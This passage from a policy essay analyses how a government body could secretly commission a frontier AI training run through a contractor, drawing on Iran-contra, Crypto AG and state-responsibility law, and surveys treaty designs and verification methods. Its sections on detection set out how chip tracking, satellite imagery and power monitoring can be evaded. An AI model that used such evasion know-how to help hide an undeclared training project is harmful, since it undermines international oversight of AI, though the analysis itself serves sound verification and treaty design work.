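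In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which makes a rival tool called Predator. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over abuses of Predator. NSO was still on the Entity List in May 2026. By then it had announced a purchase by American investors and appointed a former Trump ambassador as chairman. Suppliers have also avoided controls by setting up foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council compares this with Chinese companies' use of Singapore subsidiaries to reach American AI models.

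### A private network for a war Congress had stopped funding

In October 1984 the US Congress barred military aid to the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The ban, known as the Boland Amendment, lasted two years. President Ronald Reagan told his national security advisers to keep the contras alive "body and soul" and also to obey the law. *Chapter 27* of the Independent Counsel's final report on the Iran-contra affair calls these objectives virtually incompatible.

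The job went to Oliver North, an officer on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. With Richard Secord, a retired general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman, he set up a private organisation they called the Enterprise. According to the American Presidency Project, the Enterprise had aircraft, pilots, an airfield, a ship and secret Swiss bank accounts, and was the secret arm of the NSC staff for 16 months.

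The money came from foreign governments, wealthy American donors and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. In the *Executive Summary* of his final report as independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh counted more than $47 million passing through the Enterprise's accounts. That is roughly $140 million in today's money, about half the cost of M's training run.

The operation's defenders argued that the ban covered only intelligence agencies and money voted by Congress, so it did not apply to North, who worked on the NSC staff and used private donations to pay private people to do the work. But Congress had banned indirect as well as direct support, and the NSC staff were organising and directing the operation. They had also concealed it from Congress, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that it was legal.

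The Enterprise became public by accident. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes and captured an American crew member, who said he worked for the CIA. A Lebanese publication reported the arms sales to Iran a month later, and the attorney general soon announced that some of the proceeds had gone to the contras.

Congress published its findings in November 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Findings Leave Little Doubt Laws Were Violated* (1987) notes that the report avoided conclusions about who had broken the law, although it found that NSC staff had acted "in violation of the Constitution and applicable laws". Walsh concluded more specifically that providing and coordinating the support had violated the Boland Amendment. He rejected the idea of a rogue operation and blamed executive branch efforts to evade congressional oversight. He found no credible evidence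 that Reagan had committed a crime, and could not prove that Reagan knew of the diverted money.

The courts never fully tested that conclusion. The charge closest to the Boland violation accused North, Secord, Hakim and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, of conspiring to defraud the United States. The judge ruled the charge legally sound but later dismissed it because the administration would not declassify documents that North needed for his defence. Juries convicted North and Poindexter of other offences, including obstructing Congress, but appeals courts reversed those convictions because of the two men's immunised testimony to Congress. President George H. W. Bush pardoned three CIA officials and the former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had not yet gone to trial.

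M would have the same protection. If prosecutors charged one of its officials over a secret contract with F, the government could refuse to release the documents that a fair trial required, and the case would collapse.

Secrecy also made it easier for the participants to enrich themselves. One associate hid his income from the tax authorities, and Hakim admitted illegally supplementing North's salary. Walsh attributed such crimes partly to the lack of normal accounting. F's invoices for a secret training run would be just as hard for anyone outside M to check.

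### The hidden owners of Crypto AG

Crypto AG, founded in Switzerland in 1952, sold cipher machines that governments used to protect their messages. According to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, the company sold manipulated machines for decades, which let the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, read much of what its customers sent. Journalists revealed in February 2020 that the two agencies had secretly owned the company.

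According to a CIA history obtained by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, the CIA and the BND bought Crypto in 1970. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names by using bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register had to list the owners. To customers, Crypto looked like a private company in a neutral country. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

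GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, says the foreign intelligence service had reliable information from autumn 1993 about who owned Crypto AG and that its machines were weak, well before the public knew. The service then started collecting technical details and customer lists so that it too could read the messages. Swissinfo reports that the intelligence helped Switzerland in a hostage crisis with Libya.

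*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) notes that the service's leaders did not tell the minister responsible what they knew. According to the French version of the committee's findings, GPDel (2020), nobody told the new agency's director either when it replaced the service. He learned of the matter some years later and rejected any responsibility for it. His successor, whom he had not told, reviewed the matter in 2019. SecurityWeek reports that the government found out only late in 2019, and that the committee still held it partly responsible because the company had exported vulnerable machines for years.

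Swiss ministers and legislators had formal authority over the service, but they could do little with it while nobody told them about Crypto. The case also shows that a government agency may prefer to benefit from another state's proxy when it discovers one. If F trained M's model in a partner state, that state's intelligence service might find out and ask for a copy.

### The AI routes these cases resemble

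| Case | How those involved justified or hid it | Closest AI route | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data purchases | The agencies say the law allows them | Work that a definition or exclusion leaves out; renting chips abroad before November 2026 | Agency policies; a stronger bill lapsed |
| Riva Networks | The FBI says the contractor hid the tool | A contractor that uses restricted chips, a barred model or distillation without telling its client | A 2023 executive order, which agencies apply to themselves |
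| The Enterprise | Defenders said the ban did not cover the NSC staff or private money; officials hid the operation from Congress | A project that parliament refused to fund, paid for by donors or a partner state | Since 1991, written approval and disclosure of outside parties |
| Crypto AG | The owners hid behind bearer shares | A shell company or front organisation with secret owners | Tighter limits on bearer shares |

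The data purchases are the closest match for most domestic AI rules. *Carpenter* covered a demand to a phone company, and the agencies bought similar records instead. M may similarly avoid California's transparency report by taking F's written analysis instead of the model, and neither has to lie to do so. A legislature can fix this kind of gap by changing the wording, as the Commerce Department did for rented chips in November 2026, but as the lapsed House bill shows, a known gap can stay open for years.

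If the FBI's account is true, changing the wording would not have stopped Riva, because the bureau had already told its contractors not to use NSO. An AI ministry that relied on a similar instruction could receive a model that F had trained on smuggled chips or improved with answers copied from a competitor, and it might prefer not to ask how the model was made. A contract could require F to list its suppliers and let M inspect its records. Those terms would help protect an honest ministry and make it harder for a dishonest one to claim it didn't know. They would not protect the public from a ministry that wanted the result and chose not to inspect.

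The Enterprise had to find donors because its war made no money. F might not need any, since investors could pay for a model they expected to sell later. A parliament that tried to stop M's project by refusing to fund it would therefore have less control than Congress had over the contras. It would do better to pass a statute, with penalties, that forbids M to direct the work, whoever pays for it.

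The response to Iran-Contra came closest to closing the gap it exposed. Under a 1991 law, a president must approve a covert action in writing and report the approval to the intelligence committees. The approval must name every government body that takes part and state whether an outside party will fund the action or play a significant part in it. Private donors and foreign governments count as outside parties, but contractors that work for the government do not. The law does not apply to M, because training a model is not a covert action. An equivalent rule for secret AI projects would have to cover contractors, or M could hire F under an ordinary classified contract without having to name F.

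## When a state answers for the acts of its proxy

The contras were also at the centre of the leading international case on proxies. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, and won in June 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped them choose targets. The Court held it responsible for this support but not, in general, for the contras' own crimes, because a state that pays for a force does not necessarily control what the force does.

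M could use the same distinction. If a treaty banned F's training run, the other parties would have to show either that the run counted as an act of M's state or that M had broken the treaty by its own conduct. How much they would have to prove depends partly on the general law and partly on the treaty's wording.

### The general rules

The standard text is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 8, the most important one for proxies, as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches a duty it owes. The articles do not define those duties, which come from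 treaties and other law.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. M is an organ, so its state answers for the contract M signs and the money it pays, even if national law treats M as a separate legal person. Under Article 7, the state also answers when officials exceed their powers or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity.

Article 5 extends the state's responsibility to bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The United Nations edition of the articles gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for how the company uses those powers but not for its ticket sales. Training a language model is closer to selling tickets than to policing, so Article 5 would probably not cover F unless the law gave F a public power, such as intercepting messages.

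Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the wrongful act itself.

Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The Court held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of Iran. Approving of private conduct or benefiting from it is usually not enough. When unknown men abducted a war crimes suspect and handed him to the NATO-led force in Bosnia, a tribunal found that the force was a "mere beneficiary" and had not adopted the abduction. M would likewise be a mere beneficiary if it bought access to F's finished model. It would adopt the project if its government announced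 the project as its own and ordered F to continue training.

### Effective control and overall control

International courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court required "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed their crimes. It accepted that the contras depended heavily on American support, but reasoned that they could still have committed the crimes without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States directed or enforced those particular acts.

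In 1999 the appeal judges of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They had to decide whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces closely enough to make the war in Bosnia an international one. They required "overall control": the state must help to plan and supervise the group's operations as well as pay for and equip it, but need not order each operation. They argued that states should not escape responsibility by having private individuals do what officials may not, and that a state that runs an organised group should answer for all the group's activities, just as it answers for its own soldiers when they disobey orders.

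The Court returned to the effective control test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, when it decided whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica. It said that the tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to settle the law on states. It also saw no reason why the same degree of involvement should both make a war international and make a state responsible for a particular crime. Its main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the overall control test stretched this principle "almost to breaking point". Bosnia had argued that genocide consists of many acts, so the Court should ask who controlled the whole campaign. The Court refused to change the test for one type of wrong unless states had clearly agreed on a special rule.

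An AI treaty could contain such a rule. Without one, M's accusers should expect the Court to require effective control. The tribunal's argument about evasion is persuasive and fits M's motive well. But the Court's worry is also reasonable, since under the looser test a state could be held responsible for crimes it neither wanted nor knew about.

The choice of test affects fewer cases than one might expect from the dispute, because under both, a state must do more than fund its proxy. The tests would give different results mainly where M's officials sit on F's board and help plan its research every quarter, but nobody can show that they directed the illegal run.

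### Four versions of M and F

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, M's state is a party, and F completes its run of 2 × 10^26.

If M ordered the run in a written contract, the run is attributable to M's state because F acted on instructions. A cautious ministry might instead contract for the best model F can train with 9 × 10^25 operations. If F then used more than twice as many, M would argue that F had ignored a lawful instruction. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully. But if M effectively controlled the run, for example by having its own staff supervise the cluster every day, the run would be attributable despite the contract.

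The law usually treats a state-owned company, including a laboratory, as separate from its owner. In a dispute between an American drilling company and Iran, the state oil company had seized property, but a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to order it. A company's conduct is attributed to the state if the state used its ownership to achieve a particular result, or if the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. The fraud or evasion exception fits a shell company with no business of its own better than a laboratory with hundreds of engineers. If national law makes the laboratory part of a ministry, Article 4 applies and nobody needs to prove control.

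If F is instead a private laboratory that M subsidises without choosing its projects, its training run is not attributable to M under either test. The Court makes an exception for a group so completely dependent on a state that it is in effect an organ of that state. The contras did not meet that standard, and F would not either, because it decides what to train.

If M merely tolerates F's work, only the failure to stop it can be attributed to the state, and that failure is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act.

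| F's relationship with M | Under effective control | Under overall control | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that orders the run | Attributable | Attributable | The contract |
| State-owned company | Only if the state used its ownership to get the run, or directed it in some other way | Probably, if officials also helped plan and supervise the company's work | Board minutes and ministerial orders |
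| Subsidised private laboratory | No | No, unless officials also helped plan and supervise its work | Records of who chose the project |
| Tolerated laboratory | No | No | Warnings that the state received and ignored |

Most of this evidence would be in M's files or F's. Britain had a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Its warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and it could not investigate on Albanian territory. The Court therefore let it rely more freely on inference and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. M's accusers could ask for the same treatment. But it is easier to infer that a government knew of a 100-megawatt data centre than that it ordered a particular training run there. For grave accusations such as genocide, the Court has also demanded fully conclusive evidence.

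### When the proxy is another state

The articles treat help to a partner state differently from help to a company. Under Article 16 (International Law Commission, 2001), a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrong if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it had committed the act itself. According to the United Nations commentary, the helping state must also have intended to facilitate the wrong, and it is responsible only for its share. Under the same commentary, a state that directs and controls another state's wrong is responsible for the act itself.

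These rules leave a gap when only one of the two states has signed the treaty. If M's state is a party and pays a non-party to train the model in a government laboratory, the non-party breaks no duty, so there is no wrongful act for M's state to assist. M's state could also be the one that has not signed but helps a party break the treaty, and then the training would not be wrongful if M's state did it itself. In the case of A. Q. Khan's sales to Libya, for example, Libya broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Pakistan had never signed it. So even if Pakistan's government had ordered the sales, Article 16 would not have made it responsible for helping Libya break that treaty.

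### Duties that exist now

Attribution has little practical effect in AI today, because no treaty in force limits training. If M openly ordered F's run, the run would be attributable to M's state but would break no international rule on AI.

Buying chips in breach of American export controls does not change this. Those controls are American law, and M's state has no general duty to the United States to enforce them. A smuggler can go to prison for a shipment even if the state that wanted the chips committed no international wrong. That would change if M's government had given Washington a binding promise about where the chips would stay. However, United Nations Security Council Resolution 2397 of 2017 requires all states to prevent the supply to North Korea of machinery in the customs categories that include computers. A government that shipped AI servers there through a front company would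 be breaking it.

Older duties apply to some uses of a model. A state that had F build a model to design biological weapons would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, no matter how much compute the training used. Under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This duty could cover a cyberattack that F's model carries out from M's territory, but it could hardly cover the training itself, which violates nobody's rights under present law.

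The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is not yet in force, comes closest to a rule about AI contractors. Article 3 applies it to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf", which includes companies working under a government contract. For other private actors, a party only has to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Hiring F would therefore not take M outside the convention, but the exclusion for national security and defence might.

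A future agreement would have to create most of the missing duties. It would need to ban states from training models above the limit and from ordering or funding such training by anyone else, including a government that has not signed. It would also have to require states to stop private developers from training above the limit, and it should cover possession and use as well as training. Under Article 13, a state breaches only duties that bind it at the time, so if F finished its two-month run the day before the treaty took effect, a ban on training alone would let M keep the model.

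### Treaties that need less proof

Older treaties have found several ways to hold states to account for private activity without proof of control.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes furthest in holding states responsible for private companies. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires the state to authorise and supervise the companies. The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies. Under a similar clause for AI, it would be enough to show that F's run was a national activity of M's state, without showing that M controlled F.

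The responsible state is easy to identify if F trains at home. If M hires F abroad, the host state might be responsible and M's state might not. The Liability Convention of 1972, which covers damage from space objects, has a better definition for this case. It includes the state that launches an object, the state that "procures" the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used. If an AI treaty copied that definition, both M's state and the host state would answer for F's training run, provided that both had signed.

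Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention instead requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" banned work on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A state that lets a private laboratory make weapons can breach the convention even if it didn't order the work. But the article leaves the choice of measures to each state, and a duty to police private companies is of little use when the company works for the state. The Soviet Union was bound by this duty the whole time Biopreparat was breaking the ban.

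The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. Article VII requires states to pass criminal laws that cover everyone on their territory and their own citizens abroad, and to tell the convention's organisation what they have done. If an AI treaty had the same rule, M's citizens would be committing a crime at home if they trained the model for F in a third country. F itself would not be covered, because the clause on conduct abroad applies only to individuals. Article I is more useful against M itself, because it forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention bans. Under that wording, M's payment would be a breach in itself, because M is an organ of the state. Investigators would have to find the payment and show that it helped the banned run, but they would not have to prove that M controlled F.

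Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every member of the United Nations, including states that would refuse to sign a treaty. The Council adopted it in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. States must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against such actors. However, the resolution defines a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state. An AI resolution with the same definition would cover a trader who sold models to criminals, but M could argue that it did not cover F, which has a government contract. Any permanent member of the Council could also veto such a resolution.

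### Proposals for an AI treaty

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is likely if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, it makes no difference whether the builder is M, F or a company with no government connection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement to stop dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. To achieve that, the agreement has to make states stop their companies as well as restrain themselves, as the weapons conventions do.

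If states had a strict duty to stop companies from exceeding the limit, M's state would be in breach whenever F exceeded it on that state's territory. Proof that M had paid for the run would only make the breach more serious. Scher and Thiergart expect states to be involved in future major AI projects. If they are right, a treaty that treated public and private projects differently would lead to repeated disputes about which projects were public and which were private.

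The wording of these proposals is less settled than their aims. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written for If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a book by two MIRI researchers, describes itself as an illustration and says its authors are not well-versed in international law. Government lawyers would have to decide who is responsible for a company with owners in one country, chips in another and a customer in a third.

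A treaty that regulated data centres as well as developers would remove part of the problem of proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the declared uses of large amounts of compute and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. If states had to declare every large cluster on their territory, an undeclared cluster would be a breach whoever ran it.

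Baker and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. M could still classify its contract with F, but it would then gain little by refusing to answer questions about F's data centre.

### Would states accept strict responsibility?

States may refuse to join a treaty that makes them answer for every company. A government could do everything reasonable and still be in breach because one firm had lied to it. The risk would also be uneven, since the United States has far more private developers and data centres than most countries. And a government that discovered a violation by one of its companies would have a reason to hide it.

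States accepted strict responsibility in the space treaties, but rocket launches are rare, expensive and visible. The comparison is reasonable for training runs that need 100 megawatts, because few sites are that large and a government can find out who operates them. It is weaker for a treaty with a compute limit so low that a few hundred chips could exceed it. Strict responsibility is therefore easier for states to accept when the limit is high, although a high limit would also leave more of the dangerous work outside the treaty.

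The usual middle course is due diligence, which means that a state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm but need not guarantee success. A similar question arose in the law of the sea. Companies that want to mine the international seabed need a state to sponsor them. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, was willing to sponsor a company but feared that it could not afford the liability. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a specialised international court, advised that a sponsoring state is not automatically liable for the company's violations. The state must adopt suitable laws and enforce them, and it must do more when the activity is riskier.

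The Chamber also held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, because otherwise companies would register wherever the rules were weakest. Another safeguard in the law of the sea would suit F. If a company from one country is effectively controlled by another state or its nationals, both states must sponsor it. This discourages using a host country as a screen, but it depends on someone finding out who controls the company.

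A due diligence claim can also succeed where attribution fails. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the Court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of a serious risk and did nothing. The Court awarded no compensation, however, because Bosnia could not show that Serbia would have prevented the massacre if it had tried. Under a similar duty, a subsidy too weak to prove that M controlled F could still show that M had influence over F and should have used it.

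Due diligence is a weak standard when a government doesn't want its companies to obey. M's state could pass a model law, appoint a regulator and open a few cases against small firms while M secretly paid F. A treaty could address this by combining the standards. States would owe due diligence for companies they have no dealings with, and would be strictly responsible for any project that a public body orders, funds or supplies with chips. An honest government would then run little risk of being in breach because a company deceived it. M would be in breach as soon as investigators traced its money to the training run, even if they never found an order.

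## Finding an undeclared project and the state behind it

Even a treaty that holds M responsible for everything it funds depends on someone finding the training run and tracing it to M. Hiring F hardly affects how easy the run is to find, because training needs the same chips, power and cooling whoever orders it. But it makes the run much harder to trace to M, since an inspector could count every chip in F's building and still not know that a foreign ministry will receive the model.

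*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, sorts ten methods by whose help they need. A rival government can use satellites, customs records and informants without anyone's permission. Inspections need the suspected state's consent, and chips that report on their own use need the manufacturers' cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into preventing violations on monitored chips, directing new chips to monitored buildings, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first as dangerous runs need less computing power.

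### A hundred-day run in chips and megawatts

Suppose M gives F 100 days to train its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 58,000 chips

If F used Nvidia's newer B200s, it would need about 26,000. Scher and colleagues put one H100's power consumption at 700 watts, so the 58,000 H100s alone would draw 41 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling would raise the total to 58 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts. At that power per chip, F's 58,000 H100s would need 87 megawatts.

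Most data centres are far smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and that only 335 to 1,325 of them draw more than 10. F's site would therefore need at least six times as much power as an ordinary commercial data centre, but it would be unremarkable among AI data centres. The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates is due to have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and F's run would fill between 12 and 18 of them.

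### Following the chips

Sales records cover more chips than any other public source, but they are better at showing who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI knows who owns more than three quarters of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total. F could be one of the known owners, and M's run would then take place on chips that every record lists as legitimately owned.

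Public data on computing clusters is least complete for China. Epoch AI estimated that its data on clusters in early 2025 covered 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power of clusters worldwide, but only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Even the lowest figure is five times what F needs, although many buyers share these chips.

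The most confident claim comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in July 2026 published a plan for a verified AI agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, enough for five simultaneous runs like M's. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's related estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

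The group thinks an agreement could survive this, because a hidden project with so little computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may reassure a government that fears losing a race, but it doesn't help one that wants to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed limit. Even 0.1 per cent of today's chips, about 20,000, could finish M's run in under ten months.

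Customs and bank records can fill some gaps. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, F's hardware would cost about $2.3 billion, and banks already report suspicious payments much smaller than that. But a payment of this size looks normal for a cloud company, and customs data usually include little about what happens to goods after they enter a country. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining such records into a system modelled on anti-money-laundering checks. A commercial tracker of AI data centres already exists, but it is expensive.

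### Power, cooling and satellite images

A 10-megawatt data centre can fit on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that few buildings of that size have. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use this difference to explain why satellites can recognise a site with 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

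They call satellite detection reliable above 10 megawatts, but this rests on a single study, whose classifier recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed every one below it. They also think a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. F's 58,000 chips fall within that range.

The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical about searching with satellites. It finds public images "not well suited" to discovering data centres from scratch, because recent pictures are hard to get and a finished building changes little. This limits intelligence agencies less, because they have newer images. Epoch AI often finds an address in a document such as a building permit before it examines the images.

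Images are much better for checking what a company says about a known site. In April 2025 the builder of the Ajman data centre announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture taken earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15. Estimates of computing power are rougher. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus, based on the site's cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts.

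Electricity records show how much power a site draws. A data centre's load stays nearly flat day and night, but so does a cryptocurrency mine's. The American government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average is 75 megawatts, about what F needs. Scher and colleagues point out that the power lines serving large sites are visible in satellite images. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

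### Known building, unknown work

If F trains M's model inside a declared cloud business, investigators have to find out what the chips are doing.

Thousands of chips in a training run usually calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a statistical method for finding this rhythm at a site whose declared work is inference, which means running finished models. The method needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detects training in at least three quarters of five-minute periods despite most attempts at concealment, and M's run would contain 28,800 such periods. A minority of concealment methods work better, but they slow the training or make it less efficient. The method also flags some other workloads that resemble training. If F had declared that it was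 training a model for a bank, detecting training would only support that claim.

Inspectors could also check a site's records. Under the accounting system that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work in a data centre both sides trust. They check that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a banned run. M's run takes about 140 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 240 million in 100 days, so inspectors would have to verify 100 million of them, or 42 per cent, to rule out the run. If M spread the run over a year, the site would supply 876 million, and inspectors would have to verify 84 per cent.

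Network traffic is another source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that takes a digital fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a cluster. If asked later, the operator must show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The gateway is only a design, though according to the paper a small team of engineers should be able to build a demonstration version in a few months. The later version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), excludes undeclared data centres from its scope, so the gateway could not help to find a site that F had never reported.

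A simpler idea is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else. Such a group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. This is one of the less intrusive proposals because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

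### Staff and whistleblowers

Training a frontier model takes specialists, and two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison involve monitoring where AI researchers work. If 200 of them left well-known companies for an obscure one, an analyst would have reason to investigate. But researchers also make such moves when investors fund an ambitious start-up, and an established AI company could take on M's project without hiring anyone. Monitoring jobs also intrudes on private life more than counting machines does.

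A whistleblower can tell investigators about the training run, its purpose and sometimes the customer. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues list contractors and local residents as possible informants. They recommend anonymous channels, legal support, job protection that works across borders, and financial rewards. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016.

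F's employees have less protection than this suggests. California's frontier AI law protects some of them, but New York's has no equivalent provision. American federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report certain violations to Congress or an inspector general. That statute excludes intelligence work, where a separate law protects reports made through approved channels. These laws protect employees who tell American authorities about a danger or a violation, but not an engineer who tells a foreign inspector about a classified contract, and that disclosure could be a crime.

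A treaty could require each member to legalize reporting to the inspectorate, and could offer to relocate informants. M's state might still stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that talking to an inspector doesn't single anyone out. Interviews work only if staff know something and either reveal it or lie badly about it, and F's engineers may never have heard of M.

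*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected reporting channels inside a government-led project, with formal ways to dissent and mandatory reports when training passes set compute thresholds. If M adopted them, F's engineers could warn M's leaders about a dangerous model, but they would still have nobody to tell if the leaders were the problem.

### As algorithms improve

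M needs 58,000 chips only because today's methods take 2 × 10^26 operations to produce the model it wants. If better algorithms halve that amount every year, then after three years the same model would take about 7,200 H100s for 100 days and draw roughly 7 to 11 megawatts, around the limit of satellite detection. After six years it would take 900 chips, and investigators would have to find a building with about as much cooling equipment as a supermarket.

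Lower legal limits have the same effect immediately. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a limit that about 290 H100s would reach in 100 days while drawing less than half a megawatt. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban at 10^27, which would let M's run go ahead under a licence. A treaty that covers more of the dangerous work is therefore harder to verify.

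Chip tracking is less affected than satellite surveillance when training runs need fewer chips, because every new chip still passes through the same few factories. A tracking system that began today could still account for most chips six years from now. It would not find chips that disappeared before it began, and old chips become more useful as methods improve. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, an agreement between states that don't trust each other becomes impossible.

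### Who ordered the model?

None of the physical evidence identifies M. To do that, investigators have to trace ownership, money, contracts and communications, and a government can block access to parts of each.

Company registers are the obvious place to start, but many countries keep them closed or list only legal owners, who may be acting for someone else. Public access to ownership information has also narrowed. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule giving the general public access to registers of companies' real owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their real owners. Even a complete and accurate register would not list M if M only lent F money and bought its services.

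Manufacturers can also be wrong about who their customers are. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies and intermediary design firms to get chips made by TSMC. The United States responded with a rule that makes chip factories investigate the companies that design chips and those that package them. The rule should make it harder to get chips this way again, but F would buy finished chips, several steps further down the supply chain.

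Payments can reveal a backer that owns no shares. An investigator with access to F's bank records could see who paid its electricity bill in the months before it had customers. This method fails if the money came through a bank in a country that refuses to answer questions, or if M supplied free chips and power instead of money. A payment also doesn't show what it was for. If M paid F $280 million for "data services", investigators would still need evidence linking the money to the training run.

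Contracts would show that connection, and many governments publish theirs, except classified ones. M could also buy through a large defence company whose public contract never mentions F. A law could require ministries to disclose such projects in confidence to a parliamentary committee or court. This would protect a country from its own ministry, but other countries would learn nothing from it.

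### What a cloud company can find out

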